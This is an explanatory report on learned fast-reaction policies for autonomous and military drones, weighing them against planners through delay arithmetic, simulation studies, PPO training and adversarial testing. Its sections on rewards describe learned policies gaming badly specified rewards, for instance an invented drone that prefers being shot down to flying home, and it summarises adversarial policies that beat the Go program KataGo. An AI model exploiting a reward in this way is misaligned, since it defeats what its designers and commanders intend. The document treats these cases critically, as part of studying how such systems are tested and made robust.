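# Fast-reaction AI policies for autonomous drones facing unexpected conditions during a mission

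## Learned policies, mission plans and unexpected conditions

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies some or all of a mission without a person steering it. Before take-off, its operators normally prepare a mission plan that sets out the route, the tasks along it, and instructions for foreseeable trouble such as a lost radio link or a low battery. In military use, the plan also matches aircraft to targets in order of priority, according to *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND.

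An unexpected condition here means anything that affects the mission and that the plan did not provide for. The wind may be stronger than forecast, a propeller may chip, someone may jam the satellite navigation, or an air-defence radar may switch on where the map showed none. A person on the ground can respond over the radio link, or software can work out a new plan. A fast-reaction policy, which is a neural network trained beforehand, is quicker because it can turn the latest sensor readings directly into an action within milliseconds. Scholl and colleagues recommended using reinforcement learning for this role and leaving the careful planning to conventional methods.

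It is fairly easy to show that such a policy is fast, but much harder to show that it will react well in a situation nobody planned for. Part of the difficulty comes from what a policy is.

### Planners search and policies do not

A planner is software that searches for a good plan each time the situation changes. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents one for keeping aircraft apart. Once a second, the program takes the positions and headings of nearby aircraft and computes its own aircraft's best sequence of turns for the next 120 seconds, with a penalty for coming too close to any of the others. The aircraft carries out only the first turn, and a second later the program discards the rest and solves the whole problem again.

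A policy is a function from what the drone observes to what it does next:

a = π(o)

Here o is the observation, a is the action, and π is the policy, in this case a trained neural network. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a small four-rotor drone through moving gates, sometimes upside down. The observation consists of the drone's position, tilt and velocity, the policy's previous action, and the position and tilt of the next two gates. The action is four numbers: the total thrust and the rotation speed about each of the three axes. The network produces a new action a hundred times a second, and an ordinary flight controller converts it into motor speeds.

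The training method, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error in a simulator. At every step the simulator computes a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. The reward in this case was high for passing a gate near the intended position and tilt, and the designers subtracted something for violent or abrupt commands. Training adjusts the network to make the expected total as large as possible:

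maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over many simulated flights.

Anything the designers leave out of the reward has no influence on training. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that beat human champions. An early policy kept switching the drone's motors between minimum and maximum power until they overheated. The reward did not discourage this, so the team added a penalty for large changes in motor command.

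Often the current observation does not contain everything that matters. A drone with a fresh battery and light frame may report exactly the same position and speed as one with a weak motor, although the two need different commands. The usual remedy is to give the policy some memory:

a = π(o, history)

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal numbers from one step to the next, to control many different drones. No sensor on the drone measures its thrust-to-weight ratio, but the network learns to infer it from how the drone responded to the last few commands and to adjust accordingly. Without memory, a policy that must handle many different drones becomes cautious. In a dangerous situation, it has to choose the command that would save the weakest drone it might be flying, even when the actual drone is agile enough to continue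 the task.

### Where the speed comes from

A planner and a learned policy are both meant to find the best action for the current situation, but they differ in when the computing happens. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) treats learned policies as a case of amortisation, in which the designer runs an enormous amount of search once, during training, and the network then predicts what the search would have found. In a comparison on a simulated humanoid robot, the policy took 0.65 milliseconds to produce actions for a batch of 1,000 situations, about a thousandth of the time an optimiser took to solve for them from scratch.

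Training can take fairly little computation. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 separate policies, one for each of 1,000 simulated drones, in about 34 hours on a laptop, then spent another two hours training a single network to imitate them all. That network has 2,084 parameters. The network in *MonoRace* is larger, with three layers of 64 units, and each pass through it takes roughly 10,000 multiplications. The small processor on the drone's flight controller runs it 500 times a second.

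A policy can be a lookup table instead of a neural network. ACAS Xu, a standard collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, uses large tables of advice that its designers computed in advance. Some conventional controllers can also compute their answer quickly enough during flight because they solve a small problem. Speed alone is therefore not enough reason to choose a learned policy. Learned policies are most attractive when the situation has too many dimensions for a table and a search would take too long in flight.

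This speed has a drawback that directly affects reliability. After training, an ordinary policy of this kind no longer uses the reward, and it does not compare its action with alternatives or check that the action makes sense. It computes an output for any input in the same two milliseconds, whether or not training included anything similar. Amos also points out that learned predictors usually cannot match the accuracy of the standard solvers they replace, and do best when the range of problems is narrow. He suggests checking the quality of each answer and passing bad ones to a slower solver. On a drone, this would use up some of the time the policy was meant to save, and it requires a reliable test for bad answers.

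### Three levels of reaction

"Reacting" covers jobs of very different kinds, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The most basic level of control keeps the aircraft flying. A four-rotor drone is unstable, and after a gust or the loss of part of a propeller it needs corrected motor commands almost at once. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, put the autopilot's rate at hundreds of corrections a second. No human pilot on a radio link takes part in these corrections. The policies of Eschmann and colleagues work at this level.

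The next level up is choosing a path to get around an obstacle, dodge a thrown object or stay clear of another aircraft. The time available ranges from a fraction of a second to perhaps fifteen seconds, depending mostly on how far away the drone can detect the problem. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, had a drone dodge balls using a small radar. Their system had about 75 milliseconds between first detecting a ball and issuing the command to avoid it, and the dodge took a third of a second. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), which describes a camera system for avoiding other drones, gives a maximum available time of 13 to 14 seconds in a head-on encounter.

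A threat can also force a drone to change its route or task. If a radar comes on ahead, the drone may have to go around it, switch targets, or turn back. These decisions depend on fuel, timing, other aircraft and the purpose of the mission. Scholl and colleagues describe replanning flights in seconds rather than minutes. Language models that command drones from the ground also work at this level, on a scale of seconds, while the autopilot keeps the aircraft in the air.

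Flight experiments are easiest at the lowest level of control, where a crash may break only a few propellers and the drone clearly should stay up and on course. A policy for rerouting around an air-defence site needs different evidence, because a drone can fly well along a bad route. Millisecond reactions also matter less for rerouting. If headquarters would take ten minutes to choose a new route, choosing one in two seconds captures nearly all the benefit of a faster response, and a planner might be able to do that.

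### What a delay costs at 40 metres per second

Suppose a drone is flying at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), which is faster than the 28 metres per second reached by the racing drone in *MonoRace* but makes the arithmetic easy. The distance the drone covers before it responds is its speed multiplied by the delay.

If a human responds over a radio link in 5 seconds, the drone travels 200 metres in that time. Five seconds is a round figure but a reasonable one, since pilots of crewed aircraft have to comply with an urgent collision-avoidance instruction within 5 seconds. Rorie and Fern, in *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, timed ten pilots at a simulated ground station for uncrewed aircraft. When another aircraft suddenly turned towards them, the pilots took 5.64 seconds on average to send a manoeuvre. The average fell to 3.62 seconds when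 the first alert was the urgent instruction, and rose to 8.65 seconds when they had plenty of warning. Timing ended when the command left the ground station, so a slow link would add to these times. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) gives a range of 0.2 to 10 seconds for the round-trip delay alone. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, who include the link delay, assume 4 seconds for a quick remote pilot and 12 seconds for a slow one who may also need to talk to air traffic control.

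A drone flying at 40 metres per second travels 60 metres while a planner spends 1.5 seconds finding a new trajectory. Han and colleagues report this planning time for the aerobatic planner they compared with their policy, which responded in 0.3 milliseconds. The planner is slower than many others because aerobatic trajectories are unusually hard to find.

The policy in *MonoRace* runs at 500 steps a second, so each step takes 2 milliseconds. The drone moves 8 centimetres in that time.

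Two hundred metres against 8 centimetres is a striking contrast, but it is not a fair comparison of whole reactions. The policy can respond only to what the sensors have already delivered. The racing drone's camera took 90 pictures a second, and its designers assumed a delay of 17 milliseconds per image when they tested their software in simulation. An obstacle that appears just after one picture therefore reaches the policy up to 28 milliseconds late, or 1.1 metres further on. After that the drone still has to move out of the way. Mandaokar and Rinner put the whole sequence into one formula for the distance at which a dodge must begin:

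d = R + v × (t₁ + t₂)

R is the clearance the drone needs, v the speed at which drone and obstacle approach each other, t₁ the time from first detection to the command, and t₂ the time to move aside. With the measured times of 0.075 seconds for t₁ and 0.33 seconds for t₂, and the 0.8 metres of clearance used in the analysis, a drone approaching an obstacle at 40 metres per second must detect it about 17 metres away. Processing the radar data accounts for 14 milliseconds of the delay, so eliminating that step's delay would shorten the required detection distance by 56 centimetres.

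| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Slow remote pilot, link included (Bahari Kordabad and colleagues) | 12 s | 480 m |
| Human response over a link, round figure | 5 s | 200 m |
| Replanning an aerobatic trajectory (Han and colleagues) | 1.5 s | 60 m |
| Radar detection to completed dodge (Mandaokar and Rinner) | 0.405 s | 16 m |
| Longest wait for a camera image (Bahnam and colleagues) | 0.028 s | 1.1 m |
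| One policy step (Bahnam and colleagues) | 0.002 s | 8 cm |

A fairer comparison for a dodge is therefore roughly 200 metres against 16, which is still a large advantage for reacting on board. Most of the 16 metres comes from the time the aircraft takes to move. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) had already made the related point that the highest safe speed depends on how far the sensors reach and how quickly they deliver data, as well as on processing time. A faster network does not help a drone that detects the obstacle too late. Where the sensors give 13 seconds of warning, a remote pilot who responds in 4 seconds has time to spare, but one who responds in 12 has almost none.

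### Three classes of unexpected condition

A condition that mission planners did not anticipate may still fall within the policy's training range, the set of conditions it was trained on. Designers widen this range through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physical parameters from one simulated flight to the next. Han and colleagues varied air drag by up to 50 per cent either way, the drone's response to commands by up to 20 per cent, and part of the control delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds. A 30 per cent increase in drag during a mission would therefore be within their policy's training range, even if the plan did not mention it.

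Other conditions lie outside the training range. In the same experiment, the gates moved at up to 2 metres per second during training. In simulated tests, the policy succeeded in every flight with gates moving at 1.0 metre per second, 96 per cent at 2.2, 92 per cent at 2.8 and 78 per cent at 3.4. The gradual decline is encouraging, because a cautious user could have set a limit on gate speed. But the test only took one familiar quantity a little beyond its training maximum, so it does not show what would happen with a bent rotor arm or a kind of obstacle that the policy's observation does not represent.

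A policy can also have hardly any training on a combination of parameters, even when each one is within the limits of the training range. If the simulator varies five parameters independently, all five will fall in their worst tenth in only one simulated flight in 100,000. A real drone with storm damage and an old battery could easily have all five in their worst tenth at once.

The last class consists of conditions that an opponent creates while looking for weaknesses. Examples include jamming, decoys, and watching how the drones dodge, then placing the next weapon where they dodge to. Some of these conditions will lie outside the training range, but an opponent can do just as well by exploiting a rare failure inside it.

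Success with conditions inside the training range does not carry over to the other two classes, and a little notation shows why. Let f(x) be the chance that the policy fails in condition x, and p(x) how often that condition comes up in testing. A test campaign estimates the average failure rate

F = Σ p(x) f(x)

the sum running over all conditions. In use, conditions come up with different frequencies, q(x), and the failure rate becomes Σ q(x) f(x). Engineers call a difference between p and q a distribution shift. If it only makes some tested conditions more common than before, the old results remain useful, because one can weight them again. But where q includes conditions that never occurred under p, the tests contain no measurement of f at all. Training gives no assurance there either, since the reward that shaped the policy was an average over the training range.

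When there is an opponent, the sum should be replaced by a worse figure, the largest f(x) among all the conditions the opponent can bring about. A policy that always fails in one of a hundred equally common conditions and handles the rest perfectly will pass 99 per cent of its tests, but it will fail every time against an opponent who has found that condition and can recreate it at will.

A policy trained in simulation faces a distribution shift when it first flies on a real drone, even if nothing unexpected happens during the mission. This shift comes from the simulation gap, the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the real drone and world behave. The gap can be small for one purpose and large for another. Bahnam and colleagues found that lap times in their simulator closely matched those on the real track. Crash rates, which matter most for judging reliability, matched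 less well because the simulator did not properly model the drone's errors in working out its position from camera images.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its written specification, and validate it by checking whether it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. For a drone policy, verification might mean checking that the commanded tilt never exceeds a stated angle. Validation would mean checking whether a drone that respects this limit can still get home through the weather and defences it is likely to meet.

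A drone can meet its written requirements and still behave badly in unexpected conditions, because nobody can write a requirement for a situation that nobody thought of. The racing drone's designers, for example, built it to fly alone or against one human opponent, and gave it no means of detecting other aircraft. At the same event, they also entered it in a race with three other autonomous drones. It took off first, flew far faster than the slowest of them, caught up with the others from behind, and hit another team's drone.

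## Simulated missions: learned policies compared with planners

Simulation is the cheapest way to compare a policy with a planner, because both can fly the same mission a thousand times without the expense of crashed drones. RAND based its advice about fast-reaction policies on such a comparison.

### The RAND comparison

Scholl and colleagues studied how to route a single group of aircraft through defended enemy airspace, a problem the US Air Force often faces. A good route reaches the target, keeps the aircraft out of danger and reveals little to the enemy. They built the task in RAND's own simulation software and compared reinforcement learning with an optimisation method from operations research. To use the optimisation method, an analyst specifies a quantity to minimise, such as radar exposure, and the constraints on the route, and a solver searches for the best route that satisfies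 them.

The learned approach typically did worse than the solver. Scholl and colleagues did not find this surprising, since such solvers are designed for well-posed optimisation problems. Learning had the advantage when the surroundings changed. The solver's route is based on one fixed map, so if a missile site switches on halfway through the mission, the route may take the aircraft straight past the site.

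RAND's public summary describes these results without giving success rates, run times, training costs or how far the policy fell short of the solver. The missing figures matter for the advice, because a policy 2 per cent worse than the solver would be well worth using for its speed, while one 40 per cent worse might not be.

The advice allows for mediocre plans from the policy, because they can be used at once and give operators time to work out better ones with their usual methods. Scholl and colleagues also want operators to review the routes that the policy proposes. This is possible at a headquarters that receives a new route in seconds, but not on a drone that must act within half a second.

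### When a mediocre reaction is worth having

An example with invented numbers shows when this advice pays off. Suppose we count the points a mission loses through bad routes, delays and damage. A policy that flies the whole mission always loses 5 points, whether or not a threat appears. A fixed plan loses nothing on a quiet mission and 40 points when a threat appears. If threats appear in a fraction p of missions, the average losses are:

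policy: 5

plan: 40p

The plan and the policy are equal at p = 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. The plan is better if threats are rarer, and the policy is better if they are more common.

The drone could also follow the plan until a threat appears, switch to the policy while a planner works out a new route, and then follow that route. If flying under the policy for that short time loses 5 points, the average loss is 5p points, where p is the fraction of missions with a threat. When threats appear in 20 per cent of missions, the average loss is 1 point, compared with 5 for the policy alone and 8 for the plan alone.

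That calculation assumes a perfect switch between plan and policy. Suppose instead that the switch misses one threat in five, which costs the full 40 points, and also triggers on one quiet mission in ten, which costs 5. The average loss is then:

p(0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40) + (1 − p)(0.1 × 5) = 12p + 0.5(1 − p)

| Missions with a threat | Fixed plan | Policy throughout | Combination, perfect switch | Combination, imperfect switch |
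|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 12.5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.63 | 1.94 |
| 20% | 8.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 20.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 6.25 |

The combination still does best when threats appear in about 2 to 39 per cent of missions. Above that range, missed threats reduce its performance so much that using the policy throughout the mission would work better. Below it, false alarms make the combination slightly worse than the plan. The component that detects threats therefore needs testing as much as the policy does.

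An opponent can also change p. If it learns that drones follow fixed routes, it has more to gain from moving its launchers, and past threat frequency becomes a poor guide to future frequency.

### Predictable and unpredictable hazards

*Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar contrast and reports the figures. The simulated vehicle is a point that moves one unit per step and turns by at most 45 degrees. It has to cross a rectangle of 100 by 50 units without getting wet from the rotating sprinklers in its way. For each setting, the researchers ran every method on the same 1,000 random layouts.

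In the easiest setting, all the sprinklers turn at a constant, known speed, so a planner can compute exactly where the water will be at any future moment. A*, a standard search algorithm for shortest routes, succeeded in every layout after computing for an average of 39 seconds before departure. The learned policy succeeded in 85.3 per cent of them and took routes about 18 per cent longer, but it needed less than 3 milliseconds per decision.

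The vehicle's view was then limited to 20 units, so A* had to replan whenever new sprinklers came into sight. It still succeeded in 96.4 per cent of layouts, compared with 81.3 per cent for the policy. However, the longest replanning pause in a run averaged 5.7 seconds. A drone at 40 metres per second would fly about 230 metres in that time, so A*'s success rate is a poor guide to how it would perform on a drone that cannot stop.

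The result changed when the sprinklers' speeds drifted at random. Nobody can compute the future exactly in that case, so the researchers replaced A* with a tree search, which samples possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. These are the results with the whole area in view:

| Method | Computing time per decision | Success | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 ms | 3.9% | 137 |
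| Tree search | 10 ms | 14.0% | 121 |
| Tree search | 100 ms | 52.1% | 183 |
| Tree search | 1 s | 75.6% | 199 |
| Learned policy | 2.7 ms | 76.3% | 152 |

The search was nearly useless with only 2 milliseconds. With one second it matched the policy, since a gap of seven layouts in 1,000 is too small to separate them, but its routes were much longer. Limiting the view hardly changed these figures. Iceland and colleagues conclude that the predictability of the hazards' movements matters most, ahead of how much of the hazards the vehicle can see.

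This supports RAND's finding, with some reservations. Random hazards also hurt the policy, which failed in nearly a quarter of the layouts. That would be a very poor record for an aircraft. The search may also have been a weak basis for comparison. With a one-second budget, it succeeded only 15.6 per cent of the time when it chose a new action at every step instead of every fifth. That setting alone made a difference of 60 percentage points, so a better planner might well beat the policy. Iceland and colleagues name several kinds of planner that they did not test.

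The timings also exclude training, which took 200 million simulated steps for the random-hazard policy, or roughly 100 hours at the reported speed. That much training is reasonable if the policy then flies thousands of missions, but a planner needs no such training when the task changes.

### Running the planner again

RAND contrasted a policy with a solution to a static problem. However, a planner can be rerun when the problem changes, and recent simulations show that this often works.

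In *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026), a drone had to meet a ground vehicle before its battery ran low. The researchers added gusts and satellite navigation noise, and made the drone fly 15 per cent slower than the plan assumed. With a fixed plan, the drone used some of its energy reserve in 83 per cent of cases. A conventional replanner, triggered when an action overran its planned finishing time, cut this to 20 per cent.

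*Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026) describes a drone that takes measurements and replans when the measurements change its picture of the area enough. Each replanning call took 1.1 seconds on average. In all 100 trials, the drone gathered more information than it did with a fixed optimised route, with an average gain of 21.9 per cent by the study's measure.

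In the simulated search missions of *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026), however, replanning alone brought no measurable benefit over a fixed plan, presumably because the flights revealed too little new information to make a different route worthwhile. A prior map of where the target was likely to be did improve the results.

A second of computing was not a serious problem in these missions, because a drone that is gradually falling behind schedule has time for it. The case for a learned policy is stronger when time is short and the hazards are as unpredictable as the drifting sprinklers.

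### Learning with some help from the designers

*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) simulates a mission closer to RAND's. A drone must slip past five hostile drones in a 10-by-10-kilometre area and reach a target zone. It flies faster than they do and can detect them from 2 kilometres away, while they can detect it from 1.5 kilometres.

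The drone carries three policy networks for cruising, avoiding detection and escaping once the enemy has found it. Each network estimates how much better every possible action is than the network's average for the situation, and the drone takes the action with the highest estimate. Another network predicts where each hostile drone will go next.

The full system succeeded in 88 per cent of runs, and a version without the prediction network succeeded in 80 per cent. A game-theoretic method reached 77 per cent, and particle swarm optimisation, which improves a set of candidate routes by trial and error, reached 69 per cent. Plain reinforcement learning came last with 64 per cent. Ordinary learning therefore did worse than both conventional methods in this task, and the full system's advantage came from the designers' division of the task and their prediction network. Neither conventional method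 had a predictor, so the comparison doesn't show how well the game-theoretic method would have done with the same one.

Fu and Yang state that they ran each method 50 times, but 50 runs can produce only even percentages, not 69 or 77. Even if the figures are right, the lead over the game-theoretic method is five or six runs.

Dividing up the task is an older idea. *Robots deciding their next move need help prioritizing* (Larson, 2020) describes simulated games of Capture the Flag at the University of Illinois, in which a high-level network gave each player a subtask, such as taking the flag or tagging an opponent. This helped the team adapt when the game changed, partly because only the high-level network needed retraining. But the researchers had chosen the subtasks based on their own understanding of the game, which one of them, Huy Tran, called "not ideal". Subtasks chosen for the expected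 mission may not include a suitable one if the mission changes unexpectedly.

### How the training works and why it can collapse

In an earlier RAND study, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained simulated aircraft on highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. Strike aircraft learned to cooperate with a jammer or decoy by exploiting its effect on the missile site. But the training was inefficient and sometimes collapsed, meaning that an improving policy suddenly became much worse.

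The training loop helps explain collapse. The policy flies a batch of simulated missions, giving every available action a probability and drawing one at random so that it tries different things. For each action taken, the training program then estimates an advantage, A, which is how much more reward followed than would normally be expected from that situation. The program adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the new policy flies the next batch.

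Large adjustments are risky because the policy produces its own training data. If a few lucky flights make a poor action look excellent, a large adjustment can make the policy fly badly. The next batch then consists of bad flights, which contain little information about how to fly well, and the policy may never recover.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, reduces this danger by removing the incentive for large changes. Zhang and colleagues called it a step in the right direction, and Iceland and colleagues used it for their policy. It compares an action's probability under the new and old policies:

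ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

Training then maximises the clipped objective

L = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) ]

where "clip" means that any value of ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε counts as the nearest end of the range. Iceland and colleagues set ε to 0.2.

Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.30 in some situation, and turning left had an advantage of +2. Raising the probability to 0.36 makes ρ equal to 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.60 would make ρA equal to 4, but the clipped term would still be 2.4, and the formula takes the smaller of the two. Raising the probability above 0.36 therefore doesn't increase the objective in this round.

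If the advantage is −2 instead, lowering the probability to 0.24 improves the objective, but lowering it further does not. If an adjustment elsewhere in the network has accidentally doubled the probability of this bad action, the minimum is the full −4, so training still pushes the probability back down.

Clipping makes training steadier, but it does not strictly limit how much the policy changes, because all situations share the same network and an update meant for one can change the policy's behavior in others. Clipping also does not correct a badly chosen reward, which PPO will optimize as steadily as it would a good one.

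### Rewards that miss the commander's intent

Zhang and colleagues warned that the choice of reward can change behaviour drastically, often in unexpected ways. In another invented example, a commander wants photographs of a bridge and would like the drone back. The designers give the policy 10 points for the photographs and subtract 1 point for every minute under enemy radar. They also subtract 8 points if the enemy shoots the drone down, which ends the simulated flight.

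After the drone has sent its photographs, a new radar comes on and covers the remaining 12 minutes of the flight home. The drone loses 12 points for flying home but only 8 for being shot down immediately, so the policy with the highest reward lets the enemy shoot the drone down.

The designers might then raise the penalty for losing the drone to 50 points. The drone now flies home, but on the way to the bridge it will also turn back whenever it expects a more than 20 per cent chance of being shot down, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 points cancels the 10 points for the photographs. If the commander would have accepted a 30 per cent risk for these photographs, the reward is wrong again. The penalty fixes how much risk the drone will take for the photographs, but the risk a commander would accept varies from one mission to another.

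Iceland and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. Their reward consisted mainly of 25 points for reaching the goal, with a very small bonus for progress along the way. When they cut the goal reward to 5 points and raised the progress bonus twentyfold, paths under predictable hazards shortened from 135 steps to 127, which would look like an improvement on its own, but the success rate fell from 85 to 75 per cent.

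Designers sometimes want a learned policy to produce unexpected tactics. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues used PPO to look for moves that an enemy might make against a British commander's plan. In one scenario, an air attack on advancing armour, they rewarded results and left the method open in the hope of finding new tactics. The trained force won 91 per cent of the time against a stronger opponent. In another, the defence of a coast, a unit received half a point for moving and 5 points for attacking, while a victory at the last possible moment earned 100, the same as twenty attacks.

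Planners can discuss an odd tactic that comes up in a wargame, but on a drone nobody sees the tactic until the drone is carrying it out. This is one reason Scholl and colleagues want the Air Force to train specialists who understand both reinforcement learning and mission planning. Someone who does not know what a sensible mission looks like may not notice that a policy has learned a bad tactic.

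### Opponents that train against the policy

In the simulations described so far, the hazards either ignored the vehicle or followed rules the designers wrote. Researchers can imitate an enemy who looks for weak points by freezing the policy and training a second one, the adversary, which is rewarded only for beating the first.

The best-known results come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The adversaries won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn to do the same without a computer's help.

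Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the losing positions to its training. The original adversary no longer won any games against a program defended in this way, but after further training of its own it won 92 per cent, for 8 per cent of the computing that the defence had used.
- The researchers alternated between training the program and training its adversary for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries. A new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing, won 81 per cent of games when the program searched a moderate number of moves ahead.
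- They replaced the type of neural network, and the new type had the same weakness.

More search made the program harder to beat but did not remove the problem. This is discouraging for fast-reaction policies, which give up search to be fast.

The result may not transfer directly to drones. The Go adversaries could query the program as often as they liked and practise over a huge number of games. An air-defence unit cannot do that with real missiles. It would need a captured drone or a copy of its software, plus a simulator good enough to practise in. It also has much less control over the situation than a Go player has over the board. On the other hand, Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because a robust program should be easy to build for it, since an adversary has only a limited set of legal moves and the program's average play is far beyond human level.

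Drone designers can use trained adversaries themselves. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a two-player game in which one network flies a small aircraft and another disturbs it, and each gains what the other loses. Training alternates between the two networks. The aim is a controller that can handle disturbances beyond those in its training, and this is a sensible way to find weaknesses before someone else does. Experience with Go suggests that beating every adversary in training is weak evidence that a policy will beat a new one. A useful test would have a separate team train a new adversary against the finished policy and report how much computing they needed to beat it.

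### Would a larger general-purpose model do better?

The policies above are small and trained only for their task. A large general-purpose model, like those behind modern chatbots, might recognise an unexpected situation because its broad training included something similar. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses whether militaries could use such models on drones.

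The report finds that large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but are too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks and have not yet been shown to perform reliably when conditions vary. Small models are fast enough, but too narrow for many of the decisions needed on a real battlefield. Large models also need more memory and power than a small drone can carry. A drone could use one over a radio link, but the enemy can jam the link, and a jammed drone particularly needs to react on its own.

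GovAI estimates that it will be at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. This estimate covers only whether a drone can carry the model, and the model's speed and performance on drone tasks would also have to improve. GovAI's report advises the US military to keep training large numbers of human pilots for the foreseeable future.

The work could again plausibly be split between a large model at headquarters or on a big aircraft and a small policy on the drone. The small policy would then make the most urgent decisions on its own, so its reliability would matter as much as before.

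### What the simulators leave out

Iceland and colleagues list what their simulator omits, including sensor noise, errors in carrying out commands, and hazards that behave strategically. Fu and Yang's drones all fly at a fixed height, and the hostile ones follow a simple rule to intercept. Domain randomisation cannot supply missing features like these because it only varies quantities already in the simulator.

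Training is slower in more detailed simulators. Chance and colleagues trained at 85 steps per second in a detailed simulator and 735 in a simpler one, which leaves out fuel, fatigue and maintenance. They could also run many more copies of the simpler one at once. Zhang and colleagues recommended tuning simulators to balance speed against accuracy, and they did not know how much more computing realistic missions with dozens of aircraft and missile sites would need.

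Engineers can check a simulator of the lowest level of control by comparing it with real drone flights, but they have very little real data for checking simulated missions against air defences. Zhang and colleagues point out that few such missions have taken place and that nearly all succeeded. A simulator could therefore be badly wrong about how missions fail, and there would be few past failures to check it against.

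Failures in simulation are therefore more informative than successes. In Iceland and colleagues' simulation, one policy let the drone get wet in nearly a quarter of the random layouts, even though its sensors and steering were perfect and the sprinklers were not aimed at it. There is little reason to expect a real drone with the same policy to do better.

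## Flight experiments: how small drones adapt to damage, load and wind

Real flights expose a policy to problems that simulators tend to leave out, such as late sensor readings, vibration and bent parts. Researchers have tested adaptation in real flight mostly at the lowest level of control, where the drone has to stay in the air and on course after a physical change, such as a heavier load than expected or a broken propeller tip. Designers can prepare for this by training one policy on many versions of the drone, giving the policy enough memory to identify which version it is flying, or changing the controller during the flight.

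### Training one policy on many versions of the drone

Under domain randomisation, training looks for the policy with the best average over all the versions of the drone that the simulator generates:

maximise E_ξ [ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | ξ ] ]

Here ξ stands for the parameters of one simulated drone, such as its mass, drag and motor strength. The inner average is over flights with that drone, and the outer one is over all the drones the simulator might draw. If the real drone resembles some of them, the policy should be able to fly it without further training.

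A policy without memory has to be cautious, as a simple braking example shows. A drone flying at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Suppose it approaches a wall at 10 metres per second. Without a load it can brake at 20 metres per second squared and stop in 2.5 metres, but with a heavy load it can brake at only half that rate and needs 5 metres. Since the policy cannot tell whether the drone is loaded, to be safe it has to start braking 5 metres from the wall even when the drone carries nothing.

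Training does not always produce this caution, because it maximises the average score across simulated flights. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and braking early loses half a point. If one simulated flight in 100 has the heavy load, braking late loses an average of 1 point per flight, so training favours braking early. If only one in 1,000 has it, braking late loses an average of 0.1 points, so training favours braking late, even though every heavily loaded drone then crashes. Training can therefore produce a policy that fails in a rare condition, even one within the training range.

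### How a policy can work out what has changed

A drone's response to its own commands contains a lot of information about its physics. At half of its maximum thrust, a drone hovers if that maximum is twice its weight, but accelerates upwards at 4.9 metres per second squared if the maximum is three times its weight. A policy that remembers the command can use this difference in motion to tell the two drones apart.

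An upward gust could give the weaker drone the same acceleration as the stronger one, but a second command distinguishes the two explanations. At 60 per cent thrust, the stronger drone accelerates at 7.8 metres per second squared and the weaker drone in the gust at 6.9. The policy changes its commands constantly, so this evidence accumulates during ordinary flying.

A recurrent network stores the evidence in a short list of numbers, h, which it updates at every step:

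h_t = g(h_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

a_t = π(h_t)

The network's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed during the flight, and only h changes. In RAPTOR, the policy that Eschmann and colleagues trained to fly many different drones, h consists of 16 numbers.

The researchers first tried to train a recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it was converging on a good one. So they trained 1,000 separate teacher policies and then a student to imitate them. A teacher's task is much easier than the student's because each teacher flies only one drone, and in the simulator it can observe the exact motor speeds and any outside force, which most real drones cannot measure.

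For the first 10 of 1,000 rounds, the teachers fly and the student learns to copy their commands. After that the student flies, and for every situation it gets into, the program computes what the teacher for that particular drone would have done. Training reduces the squared difference between the two commands:

minimise E[ ‖a_student − a_teacher‖² ]

Having the student do the flying matters because its mistakes take it into difficult situations that a competent teacher would rarely reach. The student then learns from the teacher's commands how to recover.

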